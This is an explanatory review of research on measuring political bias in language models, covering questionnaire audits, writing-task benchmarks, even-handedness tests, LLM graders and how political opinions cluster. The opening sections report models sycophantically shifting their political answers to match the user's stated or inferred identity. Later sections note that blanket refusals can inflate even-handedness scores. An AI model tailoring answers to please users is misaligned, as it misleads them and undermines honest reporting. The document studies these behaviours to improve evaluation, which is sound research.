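Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's apparent beliefs. If models do this during political tests, their scores depend partly on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* by changing only the asker's stated identity.

Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1) answered three questionnaires: the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,540 Pew survey questions for which the researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. The experiment produced 30,990 responses in total.

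When the prompt said nothing about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. On the Pew survey questions, 57% to 63% of their answers were closer to the Democrats' answers than to the Republicans'. Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 survey questions on which the two parties differed most and put a sentence about the asker before each one, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They did the same with the other two questionnaires.

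| Stated identity of the asker | Share of the 500 questions with answers closer to the Democrats' |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing language models | Within 5 percentage points of no identity |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker was a conservative Republican, all six models gave answers closer to the Republicans' on most of the questions. On the Political Compass, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47. Four other models also crossed from left to right, but GPT-4o only moved from −1.12 to −0.50. The researchers repeated the main conditions on the survey questions and most answers stayed the same, so chance variation can't explain these shifts.

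The conservative identity moved the models much further than the progressive one. The shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left when measured by the distance between the models' answers and each party's. The difference was less extreme when measured in shares of questions, with shifts of 28 to 62 percentage points to the right and 10 to 17 to the left. The shift to the left was smaller partly because the models already agreed with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions and had little room to move further left.

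Other cues may not have the same asymmetry. In tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, loaded terms and assumptions moved models 0.74 points towards the side the models also favoured when the user was liberal, but only 0.23 points towards the other side.

### Whether the default lean is itself sycophancy

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the left lean in ordinary audits is partly sycophancy. On their account, a bare multiple-choice question suggests an academic asker who wants a left-wing answer, and the model answers accordingly. To support this, they ran a separate test on the 30 most partisan questions, asking the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker's identity wasn't stated, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11% of the time. They named the Democrats' answer 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% for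 a conservative one. When the researchers asked for a description of the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or similar figure.

But a model that treats the Democrats' answer as correct would probably also name it as the answer a researcher wants, even if it doesn't adjust its answers to suit the asker. The models also placed the default asker almost exactly in the political middle, at an average of 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

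A further experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel is more direct evidence against a large effect. They told the models that the asker was an ordinary American answering a survey, a retiree filling one in or a student doing civics homework. If the lean depended on an imagined left-wing academic, it should have shrunk a lot when the asker was a retiree. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the retiree moved the models away from the Democrats' answers by only 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. (The retiree was still filling in a survey, so this doesn't rule out an effect of the survey format.)

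The researchers also found that the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right for a conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They interpret this as accommodation rather than obedience to an implied instruction to write like a conservative, reasoning that a model with firm left-wing commitments should have resisted such an instruction. But if all the models end up in roughly the same place, those that start further left must move further, whatever the cause. Six models are also too few for much confidence in a correlation.

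The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a single score can't predict the answers a conservative user will get. The evidence that sycophancy produces the default lean is much weaker, and Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that they haven't shown the lean would disappear with a neutral prompt.

### Identity and opinion

Users can reveal their politics by naming a group they belong to or by arguing for a position. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested these two cues separately on 13 models. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 450 short news items on subjects such as welfare and energy, each with evidence for both a left-wing and a right-wing view. They then asked the 13 models to comment on the items.

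Some prompts included a profile of the user, based on one of nine political types from Pew, but no opinion. Others included a first-person argument for one side without identifying its author. Three language models scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The researchers measured a model's susceptibility to each cue as the difference between its shifts when the cue pointed right and when it pointed left.

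Across the 13 models, those that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion (the rank correlation between the two gaps was −0.76). Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had a gap of 15.8 points for identity and −5.2 for opinion, so it moved away from the opinions users expressed. Llama 3.3 had a gap of 4.6 for identity and 10.3 for opinion. Kimi K2.5 would therefore have looked resistant to sycophancy in a test that used only stated opinions. Similarly, Törnberg and Schimmel's results for a self-described Republican may not hold for someone who argues a Republican position without naming a party.

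When a prompt included both the user's political identity and an argument for one side, their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and usually close to the larger one. Identity sometimes outweighed the argument. For example, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost seven points to the right when a user with the profile of a committed conservative argued for the left-wing position.

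These effects may be larger than in normal use, because the prompt specified that the model was writing for a user with the background described, which comes close to asking for a tailored answer. The judges' scores are also imprecise, correlating at 0.63 with human ratings on a sample of 100 comments. The five policy areas did not include immigration.

### Personalised answers in real accounts

Most users don't tell a chatbot which party they support, but it may still infer their politics from the conversation. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested this by having language models play users with different political views and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Both chatbots adapted to the simulated users' ideology over several turns, even though the users never stated it.

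For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton team recruited 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent the same election questions to each participant's own ChatGPT account four times, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two LLM judges rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told which answers used memory.

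ChatGPT gives a somewhat different answer every time, but the repeated questions let the team separate the effect of memory from chance. An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's party. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

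These effects are far smaller than those in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, although the scales differ. This is probably partly because an account's memory may contain little about its owner's politics, and because many of the questions asked for facts, such as where the candidates stood. The comparison may also miss some personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off. The team calls its analysis preliminary and says the numbers may change. For now, it suggests that personalisation changes political answers only slightly for most users, and that adding a phrase such as "as a conservative Republican" shows how far a model's answers can shift more than it shows the typical shift.

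### What a questionnaire study must vary and report

A developer who tests a model before and after the tax change should use many set-ups, and the same ones both times. Suppose a model's coordinate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across set-ups. If the developer picks one set-up at random for each test, the difference between the two scores will have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points even if the model hasn't changed. Averaging over 300 random set-ups for each test reduces that to about 0.12.

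Testing a model with the same set-ups before and after a change removes more of the noise, but only if a given wording affects the model the same way both times. Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four models on eight sets of text and compared their Political Compass scores with those of the originals. In Gemma and Mistral, fine-tuning changed the effect of the wording as well as the average score.

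They also found that fine-tuning on politically neutral text shifted the scores about as often as fine-tuning on political text. So if a developer fine-tunes a model to change its stance on taxes and its stance on immigration also shifts, the second shift could be a side effect of fine-tuning in general. To check, the developer needs to compare the model with a second copy fine-tuned in the same way on neutral text.

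The study should also vary the asker, with at least one left-wing identity, one right-wing identity and none, and report the results separately, because the average over the three could stay the same even if the answers to conservative users changed a lot. For each kind of asker, it should also report how often the model picks an option without being forced and how often it fails to answer. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite short biographies of the user, only 59% of the prompts produced a usable answer, so they left the model out of that analysis. Failures were more common for conservative users.

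An average over 14 languages and several odd instructions may describe a situation that no user is ever in, so more set-ups aren't always better. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* recommends testing models in ways that resemble how people will use them, and limiting claims to what was tested. A developer whose client serves English-speaking customers could report how much the model's answers on asylum varied in English, across a stated set of wordings and for each kind of asker. That would be more useful to the client than a new pair of Political Compass coordinates.

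## Measuring slant in written answers

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot ask for an essay, a speech or an explanation rather than giving it a questionnaire, and a model can slant any of these texts. To measure this slant, researchers collect requests like those of real users, have a model respond, classify the stance or slant of each response, and compare the results with a reference such as voters' opinions, parties' positions or the help that the same model gives to the other side.

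### Many writing tasks on many issues

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. About 32,000 of the English messages concerned political issues, and 8,700 of those asked for help with a text. The researchers drew up a list of 212 issues from the political messages. Four graduate students then turned the writing requests into 3,916 different templates by cutting out the issue and keeping the user's wording and spelling, including errors such as "poeem". Each issue has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Combining every template with every version of each issue gives 2.49 million prompts, of which the researchers used 636,000 to test eight models.

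Using this many templates is useful because the wording of a request strongly affects the text. Amayuelas and colleagues had each of their 11 models write ten neutral texts per topic in each of 16 languages, using a different prompt for each text. Differences among the ten texts accounted for 88% of the total variance in their scores. The figure was the same at a temperature of zero, so the variation came from the prompts rather than from random sampling. A single essay is therefore very weak evidence of how a model writes about a topic such as immigration.

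Röttger and colleagues labelled each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. They say a model has a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts on the neutral version get the same label. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues. It was balanced on 69 of these, including the ethics of abortion, and took a side on the other 111. Few users would want balance on some of those 111, such as racism and domestic violence, but the model also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, which many Americans oppose. The other seven models behaved almost identically, except that Alibaba's Qwen wrote more favourably about China's political system.

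These labels show whether a text is for or against something, but not whether that position is left or right. To relate the two, the researchers used votes on 20 issues from visitors to the website iSideWith who had given their party. For voters and models alike, they subtracted the share against from the share in favour. On the ethics of the death penalty, Democrats scored −0.04, close to an even split, while the largest models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. All the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The voters were volunteers and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole, so the direction of the models' lean is more certain than its size.

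The positive and negative versions measure whether a model will argue for the side a user has chosen. GPT-4o mini mostly did so on 167 issues when asked for a positive text and on 197 when asked for a negative one. Its default stance still mattered, since the more often its neutral texts on an issue were purely positive, the less often it wrote a purely negative text on request (correlation −0.65).

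Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, used the same method to compare languages. They combined 60 issues from American and Chinese news with 100 templates, three versions and two languages to make 36,000 prompts, which they gave to two American and two Chinese models. On issues concerning China, 10.9% of the English texts by China's DeepSeek-V3 were purely positive, compared with 30.2% of its Chinese texts. For Meta's Llama 3.3, the shares were 7.0% and 16.7%. Overall, the prompt's language made slightly more difference than the model's country of origin, so a result in English may not hold for users who write in another language.

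Slotting an issue into another person's request, as templates do, can produce a prompt that nobody would write. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) had people and language models rank three prompts at a time by how likely a real user was to have typed them. The people put the real prompt first 39% of the time, one written from scratch by a language model 36%, and the templated one 25%. The language models distinguished the templated prompts from the others even more sharply. A model might therefore detect a test and behave differently, though Chalkidis didn't show that this happens. He did show that templated and fully synthetic prompts give different results for the same model. With neutral requests, templates exaggerated the model's lean in whichever direction the inserted phrase pointed.

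### Six models on Swedish politics

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a study that Chalmers University of Technology publicised in October 2026, is a good test of how far this method can go. The researchers combined 97 proposals from three Swedish voting-advice questionnaires, plus ten of their own, with 77 writing tasks from IssueBench in three versions. This produced 24,717 prompts for each of the six models.

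Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the texts on the five-step scale, which the researchers converted to numbers from +2 (only in favour) to −2 (only against). A model's position on a proposal is the average over its texts, leaving out refusals. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that were only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against:

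(2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The table compares Grok with the other models on five of the proposals where they differed:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Deport foreigners at once, even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
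| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

The last two rows point to a problem with the absolute scores. On average, the other five models wrote in favour of both a third legal gender and repealing the existing reform, although these proposals pull in opposite directions. This is probably because the "neutral" requests weren't neutral. For example, one was for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that followed the request would argue in favour. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals when given the neutral version. Chalkidis warned about this effect. The models can still be compared with each other because they all received the same requests, and Grok was more conservative than the others on both gender proposals.

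In comments published by Chalmers University of Technology, Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects the result to Elon Musk's stated wish for Grok to reflect his own views. The study can't confirm this connection because it compares finished models without changing them.

The finding that most models are near the middle of Swedish politics is weaker than it looks. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates, and none of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant. The scoring also contributes to the result, because parties could only score −2, −1, +1 or +2 on a proposal. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would therefore be at least one point away from every party, and closest to the party with the mildest positions. GPT came close to this, with mostly neutral texts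 on 77 proposals.

### Mirrored requests

A test can also avoid outside references by comparing a model's help for one side with its help for the other. The tester writes pairs of requests that differ only in the side they support, such as an essay for admitting more asylum seekers and an essay for admitting fewer. Suppose a grader rates the help in each answer from 0 to 10. The score for pair i is a difference:

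dᵢ = Lᵢ − Rᵢ

Lᵢ is the rating for the left-wing request and Rᵢ the rating for the right-wing one. In this invented example, the model refuses both requests about abortion:

| Topic | Left-wing request | Right-wing request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Asylum | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Gun control | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Abortion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average difference is 0, so the model doesn't favour either side overall. But the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign, is 2 points, and only half of the pairs have equal scores. A developer who wants to know whether changing the model's answers on taxes has affected its answers on immigration needs the separate differences, because the average could stay at zero while the model became less fair on both topics.

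The two refusals count as perfectly even-handed, so a model that refused every political request would get the top score for even-handedness while being useless to anyone who wanted help with a political text.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 American topics, including requests for essays, stories and jokes. The grader reads both answers in a pair and chooses whether A is better, B is better, or they are similarly helpful, rather than rating each answer separately. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%. Anthropic also measures how often a model refuses and how often it mentions opposing views, so blanket refusals can't go completely undetected.

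In Anthropic's test of its own and competitors' models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. Anthropic also ran Claude with a system prompt that included instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. The company had a political reason to want a good result, since it published the test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke" AI, as Roytburg (2025) notes in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*. In its favour, Anthropic reported that two competitors scored higher than Claude, and it released the prompts and grading instructions for others to use.

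Phan, Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety used them in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 90%, but Grok 4.3 scored only 53%, compared with the 96% Anthropic had reported for Grok 4. The gap may not mean that Grok became less fair, since the model was newer and the settings may have differed, but it does mean that one version's score is a poor guide to the next version's.

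Phan and colleagues also designed a test to stop models from scoring well by refusing or hedging. It pairs subjects with similar roles in American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asks models to both praise and criticize each. Sentiment Consistency is higher when the two answers use similar framing and caveats. Helpfulness Consistency, despite its name, is the average helpfulness of the individual answers. A model that hedges on everything scores high on the first and low on the second. GPT-5.5 scored 38% on Sentiment Consistency and 76% on Helpfulness Consistency, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47% and 88%. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's even-handedness instructions, sentiment became more consistent but helpfulness fell by about as much.

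Any mirrored test assumes that the two requests deserve equal treatment. That is reasonable for two essays on asylum policy, but harder to defend for some of the pairs that Phan and colleagues use, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The two presidents did different things, so a fair criticism of one needn't look like a fair criticism of the other.

### Graded conversations

OpenAI grades single answers instead of pairs. Its test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions: strongly liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and strongly conservative. On border policy, the strongly liberal version mentions "racist border militarization", while the strongly conservative one describes the country as "being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, then grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five kinds of bias:

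- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant with similar language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other when the user hasn't requested that
- refusing without a good reason

An unjustified refusal counts against the model even if it would refuse the other side too, so a model can't hide bias by refusing both sides, as it can with mirrored requests. But a model whose overall score rises from 0.05 to 0.10 has become more biased by OpenAI's standard and could have moved left or right. The five versions of a question can also differ in subject as well as slant. The mildly liberal question about the border concerns conservatives' motives, while the mildly conservative one concerns the costs of an open border. A difference between their scores could therefore come from either the subject or the slant.

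Among the older models, o3 had the highest bias score, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was low on neutral and mild questions and higher on strongly worded ones, especially liberal ones. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most requests have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in one political response out of ten. OpenAI defined the standard, wrote the questions, supplied the grader and made the product, so its results are best for comparing its own models with each other.

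### Ratings by ordinary users

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in *AI’s Political Architecture* that companies shouldn't grade themselves, because a biased model may not detect its own bias and the public has little reason to trust the result anyway. He proposes surveying ordinary readers instead, as he did with Westwood and Grimmer in their study of perceived slant. Hall discloses that Meta, which makes Llama, pays him for advice on unrelated matters.

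In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), respondents saw the strongest left-wing slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in those of Musk's xAI. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. In a later round, on models available by late summer 2025, xAI's Grok ranked as the most left-wing. This is hard to reconcile with Grok's conservative texts in Sweden a year later, but the version, the questions and the country were different.

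When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness" and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Respondents saw the answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance", and respondents trusted them more. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant higher in quality.

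User ratings avoid having a model judge itself, but they measure only the slant that people notice. A text that leaves out an important argument may seem fair to readers who have never heard that argument. Large surveys are also too expensive to repeat for every new model, so nearly everyone else uses a language model as the judge.

### Language models as judges

People don't fully agree about slant either, which limits how well any judge can do. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts judged whether answers were neutral and, if not, which way they leaned. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.72 on neutrality and 0.65 on direction. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.67.

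Language models do fairly well when they only have to decide whether a text is for or against a named issue. Röttger and colleagues tested 13 models on 500 texts that people had labelled. The best model scored 0.77 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and counts every label equally. Most of its errors were over whether a text was "only" or "mostly" on one side, and it almost never confused a text in favour with one against. Lim and Röttger got 0.81 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Swedish study also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its researchers had not yet finished checking the model's labels against human ones.

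Finer scores are less reliable. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), the judges' 0-to-10 scores for answers about abortion correlated at 0.67 to 0.76 with those of one human coder, the study's author. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that adding steps to the scale can make a judge less accurate. Accuracy on the political leaning of news sentences fell from 0.58 with three steps to 0.48 with 21. However, the human labels described the news outlet rather than the sentence, which would limit any judge's accuracy.

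Judges also disagree with each other. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three models score the same texts, and any two of them agreed on whether a text was for, against or neutral in only 61% to 72% of cases. Anthropic reports much higher agreement, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 giving the same verdict on 92% of pairs. But most pairs are even-handed, so two graders would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

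κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Anthropic gives a kappa of 0.55, which implies a chance agreement of about 82%. The two graders' agreement was therefore only a little more than halfway from chance to perfect. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that they differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user wanted, while Claude rated such pairs uneven. So part of Llama 4's low score depends on what the grader counts as help.

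The judge may also have a political lean. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, whereas a left-leaning judge might be expected to mistake left-wing texts for neutral ones. The models also recognised 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. A judge with these errors would exaggerate a model's left lean and miss a move to the far right, which the developer in the running example might need to detect.

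The choice of judge affects the measured level of bias much more than it affects comparisons between topics or models. The three judges that Amayuelas and colleagues used agreed on the worst topics but marked from 2.8% to 14.1% of the pairs as uneven. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts, one judge gave consistently higher bias scores than the other, but they ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.93). Quoting "94% even-handed" without naming the judge therefore makes little sense. Saying that a model is "more even-handed than the previous version" is safer if the same judge graded both.

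A judge's errors make a real change look smaller, even when they are equally common on both sides. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of the texts on each side. If the share of a model's texts that oppose immigration rises from 20% to 70%, the judge's labels will show a rise from 26% to 66%, or 40 points instead of 50. If changing a model's opinions on taxes shifts its opinions on immigration only slightly, these errors could hide the shift, so the developer should have people label a sample of the texts from before and after the change.

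### Whether accuracy and balance conflict

All these tests reward some form of balance, and critics object that on factual questions balance can make a model less accurate. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that immigrants gain jobs at natives' expense, and another asks for one arguing the opposite. Most economists reject the first claim, so a model that reports the research honestly will have more evidence for the second essay. Anthropic instructs the grader to compare the evidence in the two answers, including statistics and expert testimony, and the grader may therefore mark the pair as uneven. The model could make the essays even only by inventing evidence for the first or leaving evidence out of the second.

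Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality isn't always desirable, and Ceron and colleagues add that giving every opinion an equal chance could mean defending Nazism. Hall gives an example from February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and Gemini left it to the user to decide. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence from Fulay and colleagues that models trained to be truthful tend to lean left, so some of the measured lean could be a side effect of training for accuracy. This evidence is inconclusive, because the examples used to teach truthfulness could themselves be slanted.

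The developers of these tests reply that the two aims are compatible. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives only where there is no factual or moral consensus. OpenAI accepts that a model may match a user's tone, as long as the facts stay the same. Phan and colleagues argue that a strong opinion isn't a bias if the model applies the same standards to both sides. Many of the slanted answers in these studies also have little to do with facts. For example, Alibaba's model left out the victims' families when discussing the death penalty, though it could have mentioned them without being less accurate.

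The developers are right about questions of value, such as how many asylum seekers a country should admit, but the critics are right about claims that the evidence contradicts. Many requests mix the two, which makes them hard to classify. Hall accepts that this is enormously difficult and wants companies to publish how they decide.

A developer who compares a model's texts before and after the tax change should at least score the two kinds of question separately. If the model starts to write that the rich deserve to keep more of their income, its stance has changed. If it starts to write that tax cuts pay for themselves, it has also become less accurate.

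## How closely political opinions go together in people and in models

In the United States, it is reasonable to guess that a voter who wants lower taxes on the rich also wants less immigration. In most countries, though, people's economic views barely predict their views on social issues, including immigration. Language models follow neither pattern exactly. Their answers to American survey questions are about as one-sided as those of committed partisans, yet some models combine very conservative positions on taxes with very liberal ones on immigration.

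### What Converse meant by constraint

Political scientists took the term *constraint* from the American researcher Philip Converse, who gave it two meanings in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Static constraint is how well we can predict a person's other attitudes once we know one of them. In Converse's example, an American who opposed expanding Social Security, the public pension system, was probably a conservative and probably also opposed steeply progressive income taxes and federal aid to education. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change in one attitude would psychologically require the person to change another. A single survey can measure only static constraint, and people can have one kind without the other. Coppock and Green (2022) found that even political elites, whose opinions fit together well at any given moment, lack dynamic constraint.

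Converse thought that logic explained few of the links between opinions. It is inconsistent to want higher government spending, lower taxes and a smaller deficit, but people can hold all three opinions if they never compare them. American adults at the time who wanted more welfare services also tended to be keener on tax cuts.

He put more weight on social causes. A few people work out a set of opinions that seem to belong together, and everyone else receives the set as a package. The combination can surprise outsiders. The Shakers, an American religious community, were celibate, dressed plainly and withdrew from the world. Visitors who knew the Amish expected the Shakers to reject modern technology too, but they prized it and built an early washing machine.

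A package can only influence people who have heard of it, so Converse expected constraint to be much weaker among voters who paid little attention to politics. He argued that one could safely predict that a legislator known for cutting taxes would oppose new welfare programmes, but couldn't predict the same of a voter who supported the legislator because of the tax cuts.

### The replies to Converse

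Some critics replied that poor measurement makes people look less consistent than they are. Respondents misread questions or answer carelessly, and this noise weakens the correlation between any two attitudes:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

The reliability of a survey measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If the true correlation between two attitudes is 0.54 and a survey measures each with a single question whose reliability is 0.4, the observed correlation will be only about 0.22. Averaging several questions on each attitude raises the reliability and brings the observed correlation closer to the true one, but it won't create a correlation between attitudes that are unrelated. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder used this approach in *The Strength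 of Issues* (2008) and found more structure in Americans' opinions than single questions had suggested.

Changing the survey questions can also make constraint appear to change. Researchers had reported that constraint among Americans rose substantially between 1956 and 1972, and attributed the rise to the ideological presidential election of 1964. *Ideological Constraint in the Mass Public*, an article in the American Journal of Political Science, argues that constraint probably rose very little and that most of the reported increase came from changes to the questions.

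Rapoport (1978) objected that a correlation describes a whole electorate and reveals little about how any one person's opinions depend on each other. If all voters were equally liberal on both taxes and immigration, each voter's two opinions would match, but a survey would show no correlation because the voters would not differ from one another. This is a problem with language models, since most of them lean the same way.

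### The United States and other countries

Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries, all conducted since 2013. One of their scales, social liberalism, covers acceptance of immigrants, ethnic minorities, homosexuality and abortion. Another covers economic views on redistribution, progressive taxation and government responsibility for welfare and health care. They could correlate these two scales in 96 countries, and corrected the results for measurement error. A positive correlation means that economically right-wing people tend to be socially conservative.

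| Country | Correlation | Chance that an economically right-wing person is socially conservative |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.54 | 68% |
| Canada | 0.48 | 66% |
| Netherlands | 0.37 | 62% |
| Sweden | 0.18 | 56% |
| Median of 96 countries | 0.01 | 50% |
| Hungary | −0.16 | 45% |

The last column converts each correlation, r, into a probability with the formula ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This assumes that positions on both scales follow a bell curve, and it counts the more right-wing half of each country as right-wing. Someone who guesses Americans' social views from their economic views will be right about two times in three. In the median country, they would be right about half the time, which is no better than chance. Only 24 of the 96 countries had a correlation above 0.1. An earlier study of 99 nations by Malka, Lelkes and Soto also found that right-wing economic attitudes rarely go together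 with right-wing cultural attitudes.

Converse's point about attention holds in some countries but not in most. In the ten countries where the two scales were most clearly linked, the correlation rose from 0.12 among the third of people least interested in politics to 0.28 among the third most interested. In the other countries, it stayed near zero even among the most interested.

Because the median is so close to zero, it matters how Ibrahim and colleagues built their scales. Only 152 of the surveys' 1,378 different questions appeared in more than one survey programme, and the researchers used these to put everyone's answers on common scales. They also had to establish which answer to each question was the liberal one. Agreeing that immigrants take jobs away is the opposite of agreeing that they help the economy, and coding one of these questions backwards weakens the correlations. Reversing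 237 items changed the estimates more than any other decision they made.

Claude Opus 5 coded the direction of some questions after matching human coders on 52 of 56 test cases, and answers from 75 respondents simulated by language models set a starting direction for each question. But all the answers used in the analysis came from real people. When the researchers later checked each question within each survey, 1.5% of the results pointed the wrong way, so coding errors are unlikely to explain the low median.

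Differences between the questionnaires are a bigger concern. Only 17 countries had national election studies in the data, and the six Western countries with the highest correlations were all among them, so their correlations may be higher partly because of more detailed questions. When two survey programmes covered the same country, the scale that divided its people most usually differed between them. The social scale also mixes immigration with other issues, so the correlations don't show how closely views on immigration alone follow views on taxes.

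In the United States, the link also appears in a set of questions that includes immigration. Aldahoul and colleagues analysed 60,000 voters' answers to 46 policy questions and found that a single left-right dimension accounted for 32% of the variation. It would have accounted for about 2% if the answers had been unrelated.

The link is weaker in people's conversations with chatbots. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used a language model to score the political positions that users expressed in three public collections of conversations. The correlations between economic and social positions were 0.21, 0.36 and 0.27. These figures come from the 8% to 28% of political conversations in which the user took a stance, since most users only wanted information or help with a text. The users also came from many countries, so a result between the American figure and the worldwide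 median isn't surprising. Random scoring errors would weaken the correlations, but the same model scored both positions from the same text, so its score for one may have influenced its score for the other and made the correlations stronger.

### Models as their developers released them

Aldahoul and colleagues measured each respondent's consistency by coding their answers to the 46 questions as −1 (liberal) or +1 (conservative) and calculating the variance. If a share p of the answers is conservative, the variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when every answer falls on the same side and 1 when the answers split evenly.

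The median voter had a variance of 0.79, which means about 73% of that voter's answers fell on one side. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans averaged 0.61, or about 81%. The language models averaged 0.60, or about 82%, so they were about as consistent as the most partisan voters.

Much of this consistency comes from the later stages of training. The three base models in the comparison were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, while the versions with instruction and preference training were as consistent as strong partisans. More than 85% of the base models' answers stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so these models weren't simply answering at random.

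The models were less consistent when they voted on bills in Congress and Supreme Court cases. The typical model sided with the same party's usual position on about 79% of bills and 55% of cases, whereas the typical member of Congress voted with their own party 95% of the time. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the text of a bill or case rarely makes the liberal side obvious. The models may therefore have been more consistent in the survey partly because its questions made the liberal side easier to identify.

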